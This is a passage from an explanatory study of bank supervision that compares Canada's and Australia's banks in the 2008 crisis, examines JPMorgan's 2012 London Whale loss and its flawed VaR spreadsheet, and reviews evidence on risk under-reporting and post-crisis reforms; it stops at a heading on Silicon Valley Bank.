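Canadian banks mostly kept the mortgages they made, so they had a reason to care whether borrowers could pay. The law also required insurance on any mortgage above 80 percent of a home's value (75 percent until April 2007). A government corporation provided much of this insurance, which put part of the risk where the government could see it. People could still borrow heavily, since insured loans could reach 95 percent of the home's value.

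According to Estevão and colleagues, Canadian lenders also usually checked whether someone taking an adjustable-rate loan could afford the three-year fixed rate, which tended to be higher. Many American lenders had used the low introductory rate instead. The Canadian test allowed for the kind of jump in payments that had alarmed Michael Burry, and a supervisor could easily check that banks applied it.

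The economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff (2011) trace these arrangements to the nineteenth century. Canada's constitution gave the national government control of banking, and a few large banks spread branches across the country. In the United States, states chartered thousands of small local banks, and businesses that needed more money than these banks could lend raised it in securities markets. Canada's big banks later absorbed much of the mortgage business and the securities dealers, so one supervisor could oversee both. American finance developed across many kinds of firm, each with its own regulator.

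This also helps explain why Canada avoided a general banking crisis in the 1930s. OSFI and its leverage cap cannot explain that, because they came decades later. It is harder to say which part of the inheritance mattered. A concentrated system has fewer banks to watch, but it also has less competition, and any bank that fails is very large. Britain also had a few large national banks and a single supervisor, which missed the danger at Royal Bank of Scotland.

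Canadian lending standards were also slipping when the crisis came. In June 2007 the Bank of Canada (2007) reported that mortgage insurers had begun to cover interest-only loans, as well as loans to borrowers with weaker credit and to self-employed people who had trouble documenting their income. A new AIG subsidiary had started insuring Canadian mortgages the previous autumn. If the boom had lasted another five years, Canada's mortgage market might have looked less prudent.

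### The commercial paper freeze

The same Bank of Canada report described asset-backed commercial paper, a product that failed two months later. It worked much like the paper that financed Citigroup's CDOs. A separate legal entity issued it, typically for one to three months, and used the money to buy longer-term assets. Canada's market grew from C$65 billion at the end of 2004 to C$107 billion at the end of 2006. The share backed by CDOs rose from 8.6 to about 28 percent, which implies that CDO-backed paper grew from under C$6 billion to about C$30 billion.

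Many of these entities made leveraged bets on super-senior tranches. They put up only part of the money but earned the premium on the whole tranche. If an entity put up C$10 million to guarantee C$100 million, a 1 percent fall in the tranche's value would cost it 10 percent of its investment.

Investors in the paper also had weak protection. Banks promised to lend to the entities if investors stopped buying, but in Canada the promise usually applied only in a "general market disruption". If investors stopped buying because the assets had gone bad, the bank did not have to lend. The big American rating agencies refused to rate CDO-backed paper with such terms, but a Canadian agency, DBRS, rated it highly. In January 2007 DBRS began to require better protection for new programmes but kept its ratings of existing ones. The Bank of Canada noticed that yields did not move and suggested that most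 sophisticated investors had already understood the risks.

In August 2007, investors stopped buying commercial paper issued by non-bank sponsors. Most banks refused to lend under the narrow terms of their liquidity agreements, and about C$32 billion stayed frozen until a restructuring in January 2009. The largest holder was the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, a highly sophisticated investor that manages public pensions.

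A parliamentary committee questioned OSFI's head, Julie Dickson, in June 2008. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #50 for Finance in the 39th Parliament, 2nd Session* (2008), she said the market had worked well for 17 years, that OSFI did not oversee it, and that securities regulators were responsible for protecting investors. Committee member John McCallum listed the warning signs: a single domestic agency rated the paper, its terms were weaker than elsewhere, and TD had avoided it. Dickson replied that all this was public knowledge. She also said that "you always have to be concerned if a product changes over time" without your seeing it.

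But officials had seen it change. According to openparliament.ca, Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of Canada, told Parliament that third parties, including his own bank twice, had flagged the weak terms and that investors had largely ignored them. The central bank described the product accurately but trusted buyers to protect themselves, and OSFI looked only at whether the banks were safe, so this was not mainly a failure of understanding.

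OSFI's rules may even have encouraged the weak terms. International rules had set no capital charge on short-term promises to lend. OSFI thought this too generous and exempted only promises with the narrow Canadian terms. Dickson said the rule had not driven non-bank firms to adopt such terms. But Mondaq's *Asset Securitization Recent Developments of Importance*, a lawyers' account, says the terms derived from the capital treatment, and the Bank of Canada had written in 2007 that they let banks avoid a capital charge. This explanation is more convincing, because a bank that offered wider protection would have had to charge more for it. The rule protected banks at the expense of investors, but only partly, since many banks bought back paper from their own programmes to save their reputations. Dickson said regulators had not appreciated that risk.

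### One supervisor, two banks

Two banks supervised by OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, made opposite decisions about structured products. TD left the business in 2005. American Banker's *Lifetime Achievement Honoree* reports that Ed Clark, TD's chief executive, found it too complex for most people to understand and expected leaving to cost the bank money. By his account, TD had almost no write-downs.

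The Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) stayed in structured credit, and at the end of October 2007 it had US$86 billion of gross exposure and US$81 billion of hedges against it (CIBC 2008). Like UBS, it had bought some of the protection from specialist guarantors that were exposed to the same markets. One of them, ACA, had guaranteed about US$3.5 billion of CIBC's exposure to American subprime property. On 19 December 2007 Standard & Poor's cut ACA's rating from A to CCC in one step, and CIBC (2007) warned the same day that it would probably take a large loss. When ACA settled with its customers the following August, CIBC received C$33 million in cash and a note it valued at C$8 million.

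CIBC took charges of about C$7.3 billion on ACA and the other guarantors in its 2008 financial year, almost two-thirds of the common equity it had at the start of the year. It survived, with a net loss of C$2.1 billion, because it raised C$2.9 billion from investors in January 2008 and its retail business earned C$2.3 billion over the year.

TD avoided the losses and CIBC did not because their managers chose different investments. Both banks had the same supervisor (OSFI), leverage cap and domestic mortgage market, so these cannot explain the difference. OSFI did not stop CIBC's mistake, but it had made the bank better able to survive it by expecting banks to hold core capital of at least 7 percent of risk-weighted assets, compared with an international minimum of 4 percent.

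### APRA after the collapse of HIH

Australia had its own supervisory failure shortly before the boom. In 1996 the government appointed a committee to redesign financial regulation. *Regulation by Objective* (Carmichael 2009) describes the committee's work approvingly, but Carmichael had served on it and then became the first chairman of the agency it proposed, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). APRA opened in July 1998 to supervise banks, insurers and most pension funds. A separate agency polices how firms treat customers and investors.

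HIH, one of Australia's largest general insurers, collapsed in March 2001. It had not set aside enough money to pay future claims, and its liquidator estimated the shortfall at up to A$5.3 billion. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2003 that APRA had not caused the collapse but had missed many warning signs and reacted slowly. APRA was a new agency and had lost experienced insurance staff when it reorganised early on. The commission urged APRA to be more sceptical, and more aggressive where necessary.

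APRA had already started to change in 2002, when it introduced two linked systems. In the first, supervisors scored each firm's risks, the quality of its management and controls, and its capital, and combined the scores into a rating of how likely the firm was to fail. They also rated how much harm its failure would do. The second system used the two ratings to determine one of four responses: normal supervision, closer oversight, mandated improvement or restructuring. This was meant to stop supervisors from responding to a serious problem with just another letter.

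Tying a supervisor's response to risk scores helps more when supervisors judge risk correctly but fail to act than when they cannot judge it. If a supervisor accepts a bank's mistaken view of a CDO, the risk scores will be too low and the prescribed response too mild.

APRA appears to have become tougher. In 2003, it tested how lenders' housing loans would perform if house prices fell by 30 percent and defaults rose sharply. In 2004, after rogue currency traders cost National Australia Bank A$360 million, APRA withdrew the bank's permission to use its internal model for market risk and raised its capital requirement. Neither example shows that APRA could value a CDO, but American supervisors were seldom as firm before 2007, and the Office of Thrift Supervision had not asked how AIG's swaps would perform under similar stress.

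Later inquiries were more critical of APRA. A second royal commission, which examined misconduct by banks and other financial firms, observed in 2018 that APRA had never taken a firm to court over that misconduct. A capability review in 2019 found APRA strong on traditional financial risks but weaker on culture, governance and the interests of pension savers. It also criticised APRA's preference for settling matters with firms in private. APRA replaced its two linked systems in 2020.

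These criticisms mostly concern how firms treated customers, so they don't refute the argument that APRA supervised banks' solvency well. But they suggest that a failure like HIH can make an agency more aggressive about the danger it just missed and not about others.

### Little reason to buy foreign CDOs

Australia's four big banks avoided American mortgages because lending at home was very profitable. Government policy barred the four from merging with one another, which also made a foreign takeover of any of them politically difficult. Demand for home loans was so strong that the banks had to borrow abroad to meet it. They would have had to borrow even more abroad to buy the thin-margin tranches that attracted UBS, for a much lower return than they earned at home.

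One of the big banks, National Australia Bank, held A$1.2 billion of CDOs and by mid-2008 had set aside about A$1 billion to cover losses on them. It could absorb this because the holding was small. The local councils had no such protection and lost nearly all the money they had put into AAA-rated notes. They were subject to the same laws as the banks, so it is unlikely that Australians in general understood structured credit better.

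### Help from governments and China

Both groups of banks also had a great deal of government support. In Canada, the government offered to buy up to C$125 billion of insured mortgages. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research group, also lists cheap central bank loans and a guarantee of banks' wholesale debts, and argues that this help sheltered banks from the worst of the crisis. Clark answered that the government took no extra risk by buying mortgages it already guaranteed, and that it made a profit. He is right about the risk. But the banks got cash when markets would have supplied it only at a much higher price, if at all, so whether they avoided a bailout depends partly on whether this support counts as one.

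Australian banks needed the help more. Deposits supplied less than half of their funding, and much of the rest came from foreign markets that froze in late 2008. That October the government guaranteed deposits of up to A$1 million and, for a fee, larger deposits and new wholesale borrowing. *Australia Needs a Comprehensive Financial System Inquiry* (2009) calls deposit guarantees critical to stability in the crisis, and says the committee that designed Australia's system in the 1990s had rejected them. Without the government's guarantees, the four banks might have had to cut lending sharply, however good their loans were.

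Economic conditions also made the test easier for Australian supervisors. The Reserve Bank of Australia cut its interest rate from 7.25 to 3 percent in about seven months, which quickly lowered borrowers' payments because most mortgages had variable rates. The government spent heavily, and Chinese demand for iron ore and coal stayed strong. In 2009, APRA's chairman told a Senate committee that Australia was likely to be the only advanced economy to grow that year (Laker 2009, *Opening Statement*). House prices dipped and then rose again, so nobody knows how Australia's mortgages would have performed in an American-style housing crash.

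### Ranking the explanations

Comparing the two countries eliminates some explanations as requirements for success.

| Possible explanation | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Few American mortgage securities | Yes, except at CIBC | Yes |
| Concentrated, profitable home market | Yes | Yes |
| No severe fall in house prices | Yes | Yes |
| Government help with funding | Yes | Yes |
| Funding mainly from deposits | Yes | No |
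| Fixed cap on leverage | Yes | No |

The best-supported explanation is that the banks in both countries held few of the products that failed. The contrast between TD and CIBC, which had the same supervisor, supports it. The most plausible reason they held so few, at least in Australia, is that their home market was profitable, though nobody can measure how many CDOs they would otherwise have bought. Holding few CDOs was not enough by itself, since Irish banks also bought few and failed because of property loans at home. The state of the domestic property market, which is partly luck, is therefore also among the most important explanations.

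Public support comes next. It clearly kept money flowing, particularly in Australia, but covering losses as large as UBS's would have required taxpayers' capital. Deposit funding has the best statistical evidence, from 72 banks, but Australia's banks managed without it, with the help of a guarantee. Canada's leverage cap and high capital targets probably made its banks safer, though the evidence comes mostly from their timing and from comparisons with countries that differed in many other ways.

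Of the explanations for why these banks fared better, regulators' superior understanding has the weakest support. Canadian officials could describe the commercial paper market accurately but still let it fail. APRA's officials asked some good questions, but their banks held few complex products, so the officials had few chances to misjudge them. The supervisors may deserve more credit for insisting on capital and prudent mortgages, which they could check, than for any insight into structured finance.

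Two countries are too few to show how much each cause contributed, especially since people chose to study Canada and Australia because their banks had done well. In 2009 many also praised Spain, whose central bank had made lenders set aside extra money during the boom and had kept them away from the off-balance-sheet entities that hurt banks elsewhere. Spanish lenders' property loans then went bad, and in 2012 the government had to borrow from its European partners to rescue the country's savings banks.

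## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

By 2012 JPMorgan Chase was the largest bank in the United States and known for managing risk well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. That year a small team in its London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, a member of the team, the "London Whale" because his trades were so large.

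Most of the excuses offered for 2008 did not apply here. The OCC, the bank's main federal supervisor, had clear authority over the business and about 65 examiners at the bank. The products were mostly standard indices, and supervisors had just lived through a crisis involving credit derivatives. The bank's own task force published a long investigation of the loss in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March.

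### A hedge that tripled in size

The team belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out. Nearly all of this was in ordinary bonds. But from 2007 the CIO also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which traded credit default swaps on indices such as the CDX and the iTraxx, which the CPDOs had also used. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge. The portfolio bought protection against corporate defaults, so it would gain in a recession, when the bank's loans would be losing money.

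In December 2011 the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, because stricter capital rules were coming. Closing positions was the obvious way to do this, but it would have been expensive, so the traders kept much of the protection they had bought, mainly on riskier companies, and sold protection on safer ones to offset it. The premiums from these sales also helped pay for the protection they held.

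The offset failed because the two kinds of protection did not move in price together, and the portfolio lost money on both. The traders responded by selling more protection. The portfolio's net face value had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and it reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. By then the portfolio would lose money if corporate credit weakened, whereas a hedge for a bank's loans should gain. It was also too large to sell quickly, and hedge funds that noticed could bet against it and wait.

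Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, stopped the trading on 23 March. On 10 May the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion, which tripled as it spent much of the rest of the year reducing the positions. The bank still reported a record profit of about $21 billion for 2012.

### A new model and a spreadsheet error

The CIO broke its $95 million VaR limit in January, and its trades pushed the whole bank over the bank's own $125 million limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, approved temporary increases to both limits. According to the request he approved, the CIO had an improved VaR model on the way.

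On 27 January the CIO's VaR was $132 million. Under the new model, which took effect on the next working day, it was $66 million. The traders had not reduced their risk, but they were now well below the limit and could keep adding to their positions. JPMorgan kept the positions in its VaR and changed how it calculated the figure, whereas UBS's staff had kept risk out of VaR by counting tranches as hedged.

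The CIO analyst who designed the new VaR model had never built one before. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. JPMorgan's independent model review group noticed this weakness but approved the model after only limited backtesting, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process. The CIO never did. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had hurried the review.

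After the losses, the bank found a mistake in how the spreadsheets measured price changes. The analyst had meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

- intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)
- actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 1.00 to 1.10 percent, the first formula gives a change of 9.5 percent and the second gives 4.8 percent. The error halves every change, which halves the measured volatility. In the bell-curve method described earlier, VaR is proportional to volatility, so the same error in every position would have halved the VaR too.

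This error may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million. The task force could not tell whether the error affected every instrument, and thought other effects might have offset part of its impact. The CIO also expected the model to give a lower figure even when it worked as designed. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

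A reviewer could have become suspicious without finding the formula. The portfolio roughly tripled in face value during a quarter in which its owner's VaR halved. That can happen if the new trades offset the old ones, but then the portfolio should not have been losing more money each month.

### More than 330 breaches

VaR was only one of the CIO's limits. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped how much the CIO's holdings could lose if credit spreads rose by one basis point. By mid-April the CIO had exceeded that limit by more than 1,000 percent.

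A large position that stays over several limits adds to the count of breaches every day, so the breaches were not separate warnings. But someone was supposed to respond to each one by reducing the position or explaining why not. The bank's risk managers mostly treated the limits as out of date or badly designed. The task force later criticised the bank for having no simple cap on the portfolio's size.

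Another measure almost exactly matched the eventual loss. The capital rules agreed after the crisis required banks to estimate an annual loss so large that such portfolios would exceed it in only one year in a thousand. Early in 2012 this calculation gave $6.3 billion for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, but a senior CIO risk manager dismissed the results as "garbage".

The match with the final loss is partly luck, because the calculation did not predict that a loss would occur. The manager also had reason to doubt the figure, which had risen sharply within weeks. Still, the figure was easy to compare with VaR, the loss JPMorgan expected to exceed on one day in twenty. Converting the CIO's VaR of $66 million to the loss expected to be exceeded in one year in a thousand, using the bell curve and the square root of 250 trading days, gives about $2 billion. The manager's figure was three times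 as high, even though the VaR covered the whole CIO. The comparison does not show which measure was wrong, but it was a good reason to stop adding to the position until somebody knew.

### Choosing prices within the range

The traders also valued their own positions. Dealers in these indices quote a price at which they will buy and another at which they will sell, and accounting rules let a bank choose the value within that range that best represents a fair price. Until January the CIO usually used the midpoint, as many firms do.

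Suppose a trader has sold protection on $10 billion of debt for five more years, and dealers quote spreads between 100 and 104 basis points. One basis point on $10 billion is worth $1 million a year, or about $5 million over five years. If the trader values the position at 100, which a dealer did quote, instead of the midpoint of 102, the reported loss is about $10 million smaller. On a portfolio as large as the CIO's, such differences came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

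From late January the traders increasingly chose the end of the range that favoured them. For several days in March, Julien Grout, a junior trader who recorded the values, kept a spreadsheet comparing them with the midpoints. By 16 March the difference was $432 million. In a recorded phone call that day, Iksil complained to Grout that he could not keep it up. At the end of the month the CIO's reported losses for the year were $719 million, and midpoint prices would have added $512 million.

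Two other sets of prices were available to check the CIO's values against. JPMorgan's investment bank traded some of the same products and valued them differently. The CIO's trading partners also disagreed with its values when calculating how much collateral each side owed, and by April the disputed amounts had reached $690 million. A dispute that large usually means one side's prices are wrong, and here several partners disagreed with the CIO.

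In May the bank's controllers reviewed the valuations and accepted them because they mostly fell within the dealers' range. In July, after listening to the traders' calls and coming to doubt that they had chosen the prices in good faith, the bank reversed that decision and cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. American prosecutors charged Grout and his superior Javier Martin-Artajo. They dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony, so no criminal trial settled whether the two men had meant to deceive anyone.

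### What the OCC's examiners received

In December 2010, OCC examiners told the CIO to document its investment decisions and limits better. Drew objected that the bank's senior managers already knew what her office was doing and that more controls were unnecessary. The OCC did not check afterwards whether the CIO had complied.

JPMorgan told the examiners very little about the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. It reported the CIO's results in totals that combined the swaps with a far larger portfolio of bonds. In late January 2012 Drew told the OCC that the CIO planned to reduce the synthetic portfolio, but it then tripled in size. In 2011 Dimon had also temporarily stopped the bank from sending the OCC the investment bank's daily profit and loss reports, because he thought they disclosed too much.

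But the examiners also had information they did not use. The bank's regular risk reports showed that the CIO had broken its VaR limit in January and that a new model had then halved its VaR, but the examiners did not ask how. The reports also listed many of the other breaches. In February and March, as the losses grew, some of the CIO's monthly reports did not arrive, and the OCC did not ask for them until newspapers wrote about the Whale in early April.

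The OCC then questioned the bank and at first accepted its assurances. On 13 April Dimon told analysts the affair was a "tempest in a teapot". On the same call his chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, said the positions were fully transparent to regulators, which the subcommittee found to be untrue.

### The bank's account and the supervisors' reviews

In its *CIO Task Force Update* of July 2012, JPMorgan Chase conceded that the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation had been "poor", and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity. The full report, six months later, mainly blamed the traders, Drew and the CIO's weak risk staff. It criticized Dimon more mildly, finding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", as quoted in *CFO* magazine.

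Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force described its views on Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own conclusions. One of his senior executives led the task force, so its judgement of him deserves little weight. Its account of the model is more believable, because it embarrassed the bank's risk managers and gave outsiders details they could not have found themselves. The board halved Dimon's pay for the year. In September 2013 the bank paid $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted breaking securities law.

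The OCC reviewed its own work in 2012 and concluded that its examiners should have followed up on the breaches and should not have accepted totals that hid the swaps. It did not say that they had been unable to understand the portfolio, although that would have been a more comfortable explanation.

The New York Fed, which supervised the bank's parent company, also missed a chance to investigate the CIO. Federal Reserve OIG (2014), a report by the central bank's inspector general, found that New York Fed staff had identified risks there years earlier and planned an examination. After reorganisations and staff turnover, they never carried it out, and they did not discuss the risks with the OCC. The inspector general could not say whether an examination would have found the weaknesses behind the loss. Examiners in 2010 would have seen a much smaller portfolio and the old VaR model.

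### Which kind of failure

The OCC failed mainly by *not looking*. Nobody had forbidden its examiners to look, but they didn't ask simple questions, such as why VaR had halved, how large the portfolio was and where the missing reports were. They were also *given false information* about the plan to shrink the portfolio and, through the valuations, about its losses. That makes their failure from late January onwards easier to excuse, but it does not explain why they ignored the breaches, which the bank had reported accurately.

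The bank's risk managers come closer to *judging rightly but not acting*. They had the measures and knew that the CIO was over its limits, but they raised or disregarded those limits. The label is imperfect because some of them seem to have believed that the measures were faulty. Drew and Dimon relied on what others told them and may have been unable to judge the trades themselves. A few people in the bank clearly could judge them, since the deputy chief risk officer worked out within weeks of being sent to investigate that the position was in serious trouble.

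If the OCC had tried harder, it might have found that its examiners could not understand the trades. The traders could have given a sophisticated explanation of why their positions offset each other, and an examiner might not have been able to refute it.

### Whether banks under-report risk when capital is short

JPMorgan had plenty of capital, and its spreadsheet error was probably an accident. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked for a more systematic problem, using data on banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. As in backtesting, it treated frequent "violations", days when losses exceeded the reported VaR, as a sign that a bank had under-reported its risk.

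Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more violations in the following quarter. In a 2014 draft, they reported that a fall of one standard deviation was followed by three times as many violations. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain.

The Basel rules were supposed to discourage this. A bank's required capital was its VaR times a multiplier, which started at three and rose with the number of violations in the past year, reaching 3.5 after six and 4 after ten. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $10 million and its gains and losses follow a bell curve.

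| VaR the bank reports | Expected violations in a year | Multiplier | Charge before any penalty | Charge after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2 or 3 | 3 | $30 million | $30 million |
| $8.5 million | 6 | 3.5 | $25.5 million | $29.8 million |
| $7 million | 13 | 4 | $21 million | $28 million |

Reporting a low figure gains the bank little once violations have accumulated, but that takes months, and the lower capital charge applies at once. A bank that is short of capital today may therefore think it worthwhile to report a low figure. The first four violations in a year carry no automatic penalty, so the penalty for one more depends on how many the bank has already had. Begley and colleagues used a jump of this kind in the penalty to test whether banks were responding to the incentive.

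They needed such a test because a sudden market fall could produce the same pattern without anyone manipulating the figures. It would reduce a bank's capital and also make a model built in good faith on calmer data too optimistic. The test based on the jump in the rules provides good evidence against this explanation, though it cannot show what the staff of any one bank intended.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoid much of the difficulty by studying loans that several banks make jointly. Because these banks lend to the same borrower, their estimates of its risk should be similar, but banks with less capital reported lower estimates. A market fall cannot easily explain the difference, since it would affect the borrower in the same way whichever bank made the estimate. A supervisor could make the same comparison without building its own model,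 by collecting every bank's estimate for a shared borrower and asking the bank with the lowest one to explain it.

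## Whether reforms after 2008 restored supervisors' understanding

The London Whale lost billions of dollars less than two years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law written in response to the crisis. By then regulators in many countries were changing how they oversaw banks. Some reforms gave supervisors more information or better tools to judge a bank's risks for themselves. Others protected the financial system even if supervisors judged badly, for example by making banks hold more capital regardless of the results of their own risk models.

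### Reforms to help supervisors see more

In direct response to AIG, dealers now have to report their swaps to central databases that regulators can search. In 2005 such a database would have shown that one company had sold tens of billions of dollars of protection on CDOs, though perhaps not the collateral terms that ruined it. Regulators also had to learn to use the data. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the CFTC, said its staff could not find the London Whale's trades in the reported data.

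The Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data (BCBS 239) address the problem at UBS, whose reports to senior managers left out $50 billion of hedged tranches. Under the principles, a bank should be able to add up its exposure to any borrower, industry or product across the whole group, quickly and accurately, even in a crisis. The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. In late 2023 the Committee found that only two of 31 fully complied. Supervisors still depend on those banks for most of their figures.

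Large banks must also write "living wills", plans for going through bankruptcy without public money. Writing one forces a bank to work out which of its hundreds of legal entities depend on which others. American regulators read the plans critically. In April 2016 they rejected those of five of the eight largest banks. Guidance on model risk has a weaker record. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have their models challenged by people independent of the builders. Nine months later JPMorgan's reviewers approved the VaR model that contained the spreadsheet error.

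### How a supervisory stress test works

A stress test calculates a firm's losses and remaining capital in a specified bad scenario. The Federal Reserve first ran one on a large scale in spring 2009, and found that ten of the 19 largest American banking groups needed about $75 billion more capital between them. The test now works roughly as follows:

1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 10 percent and house prices fall by 30 percent. It doesn't have to estimate how likely this is.
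2. Each bank sends in data on its loans, securities and trading positions in a standard format.
3. The Federal Reserve's own models estimate the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Suppose a bank starts with core capital of $120 billion and risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion, a ratio of 12 percent. In the scenario it loses $70 billion and earns $30 billion.
4. Its capital falls to $80 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, the ratio drops by four percentage points, to 8 percent.
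5. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends to the drop. If those are worth half a percentage point, the bank needs a buffer of 4.5 percent on top of the basic minimum of 4.5 percent. It must therefore hold at least 9 percent in normal times, or more if it is one of the very largest banks.

Stress testing did more than any other reform to replace a bank's judgement with its supervisor's, because the Federal Reserve now produces its own estimate of each bank's losses in a given scenario. The method also doesn't depend on the next two years resembling the last two, as value at risk (VaR) in effect does. But the data still come from the banks, and the test can reveal only the dangers that someone thought to include in the scenario.

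### Reforms that require less understanding

The second group of reforms limits the damage from a mistake that nobody has noticed. None of them removes the need for judgement altogether.

| Reform | How it helps | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital | Banks can absorb bigger losses from any cause | How much is enough |
| Leverage ratio | A low estimate of risk cannot reduce the capital a bank needs | Whether banks respond by buying riskier assets |
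| Central clearing | A clearing house stands between the two sides of a swap and collects collateral from both | How much collateral to collect |
| Limits on internal models | A bank's own estimates can reduce its required capital only so far | Whether the standard formula behind the limit is sensible |

The central clearing rule would probably not have covered AIG's swaps, because clearing houses handle standard contracts and AIG had tailored its swaps to individual CDOs. If the rule had covered them, AIG would have had to post collateral from the first day and would have learned at once what a large position costs. It did not learn this until three years after it began selling the swaps.

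### The dog and the frisbee

Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee* (August 2012). They noted that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. They argued that regulators facing an uncertain world should also prefer simple rules.

Haldane and Madouros drew their main evidence from 100 large international banks at the end of 2006, 37 of which later needed public aid, according to Rogers in *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane*. They asked which measures would have identified those 37. Simple measures of capital did better than risk-weighted ones, and measures that counted only equity did better than broader definitions of capital. Measures based on the market value of a bank's shares did better than those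 taken from its accounts.

A complex rule can perform worse than a simple one because someone has to estimate its inputs. Suppose a bank estimates the yearly default rate on its mortgages from 200 past loans, and the true rate is 2 percent. The bank should see about four defaults but could easily see two or six, which would give an estimate of 1 percent or 3 percent. With a 20 percent loss on each default, the Basel II formula for $1 billion of mortgages would require $20 million of capital at the lower estimate and $40 million at the higher one, while the correct figure is $31 million. A flat charge of $31 million would not vary with chance in the bank's sample, though it would be wrong for other banks' mortgages.

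Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, developed the idea with Bank of England data and simulations. The later journal version finds that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are scarce and extreme events are common, as was true of subprime mortgages. They also built decision trees from a few yes-or-no questions about a bank, such as whether its leverage was above a certain level. These predicted failure about as well as statistical models that used more information.

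Both studies rely heavily on a single crisis, in which the risk weights happened to be wrong for the very assets that failed. Ratnovski and Huang's study of 72 banks, which used similar data, found no consistent benefit from more equity. And a measure that predicts failure when few banks have to obey it may work less well as a rule. A leverage ratio on its own rewards banks for choosing riskier assets, as the old fixed charge on mortgages did. Regulators have mostly kept both kinds of rule for this reason. People can also game complex rules by learning to "manage to the rules", in the words of the Bank of England's summary of the speech.

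The speech was not an argument for leaving banks alone. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that the *Wall Street Journal* took it to mean that supervisors needed no more examiners, while an economics blog took it as a reason to break up the big banks. Rehm thought many readers had misunderstood the speech.

### German banks' internal models

Germany's experience with Basel II gives more direct evidence of what happens when a bank's own estimates determine how much capital it must hold. German banks moved their loans to the model-based approach in stages, which let Behn, Haselmann and Vig compare individual loans under the old and new approaches in the same years. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, they found that the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

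An error of that size matters because it lowers the capital a bank holds. In the mortgage example above, a bank that estimates a default rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 2 percent holds $20 million of capital instead of $31 million. (Loans to companies have a different formula, but low estimates reduce capital there too.) The 2014 version of the study adds that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than the others, yet lower risk weights. These loans also carried higher interest rates, so the banks seem to have known that they were riskier and charged borrowers for it, while reporting a lower risk to supervisors.

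A long-run average will always look too low in a recession, but a recession should also have made the estimates look too low for loans still under the old approach, where the estimates did not determine capital. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related paper, found no such error in those loans. Banks may also have moved their loans to the new approach in an order that suited them, which is harder to rule out. Large banks gained most from the change, since their capital charges fell and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not use models.

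In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Behn and colleagues concluded that "simpler and more transparent rules" would do more for financial stability. Their evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The banks' staff could apparently judge the loans well enough to price them, so a supervisor might have caught the error without a better credit model, by comparing the estimates with the interest rates on the loans.

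### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

If simple rules were enough to keep banks safe, examiners would matter little. It is hard to tell whether examiners matter, because they spend most of their time on large, complex and risky banks. A careless comparison of banks would therefore make supervision appear to cause risk.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by comparing banking groups of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the groups headquartered in its district and gives the most attention to the largest. A group may be among the five largest in its district while a group of similar size ranks much lower in another. In a 2016 post for Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, they reported that a top-five group received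 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than a similar-sized group outside the top five in its own district.

The groups that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits. The safety may still have reduced what shareholders earned, because Hirtle and her co-authors found that share returns were lower as well as less risky.

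All three worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the result, but their method left them little room to influence it. A bigger limitation is that the study measures signs of risk in ordinary years, because banks fail too rarely for it to measure failures. Being the largest bank in a region may also change a bank's business in ways that matching on size and other traits misses. Still, this is the best evidence that more time from examiners makes banks somewhat safer. It doesn't show whether the examiners understood the banks better or whether bankers took more care because they were being watched.

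### Silicon Valley Bank

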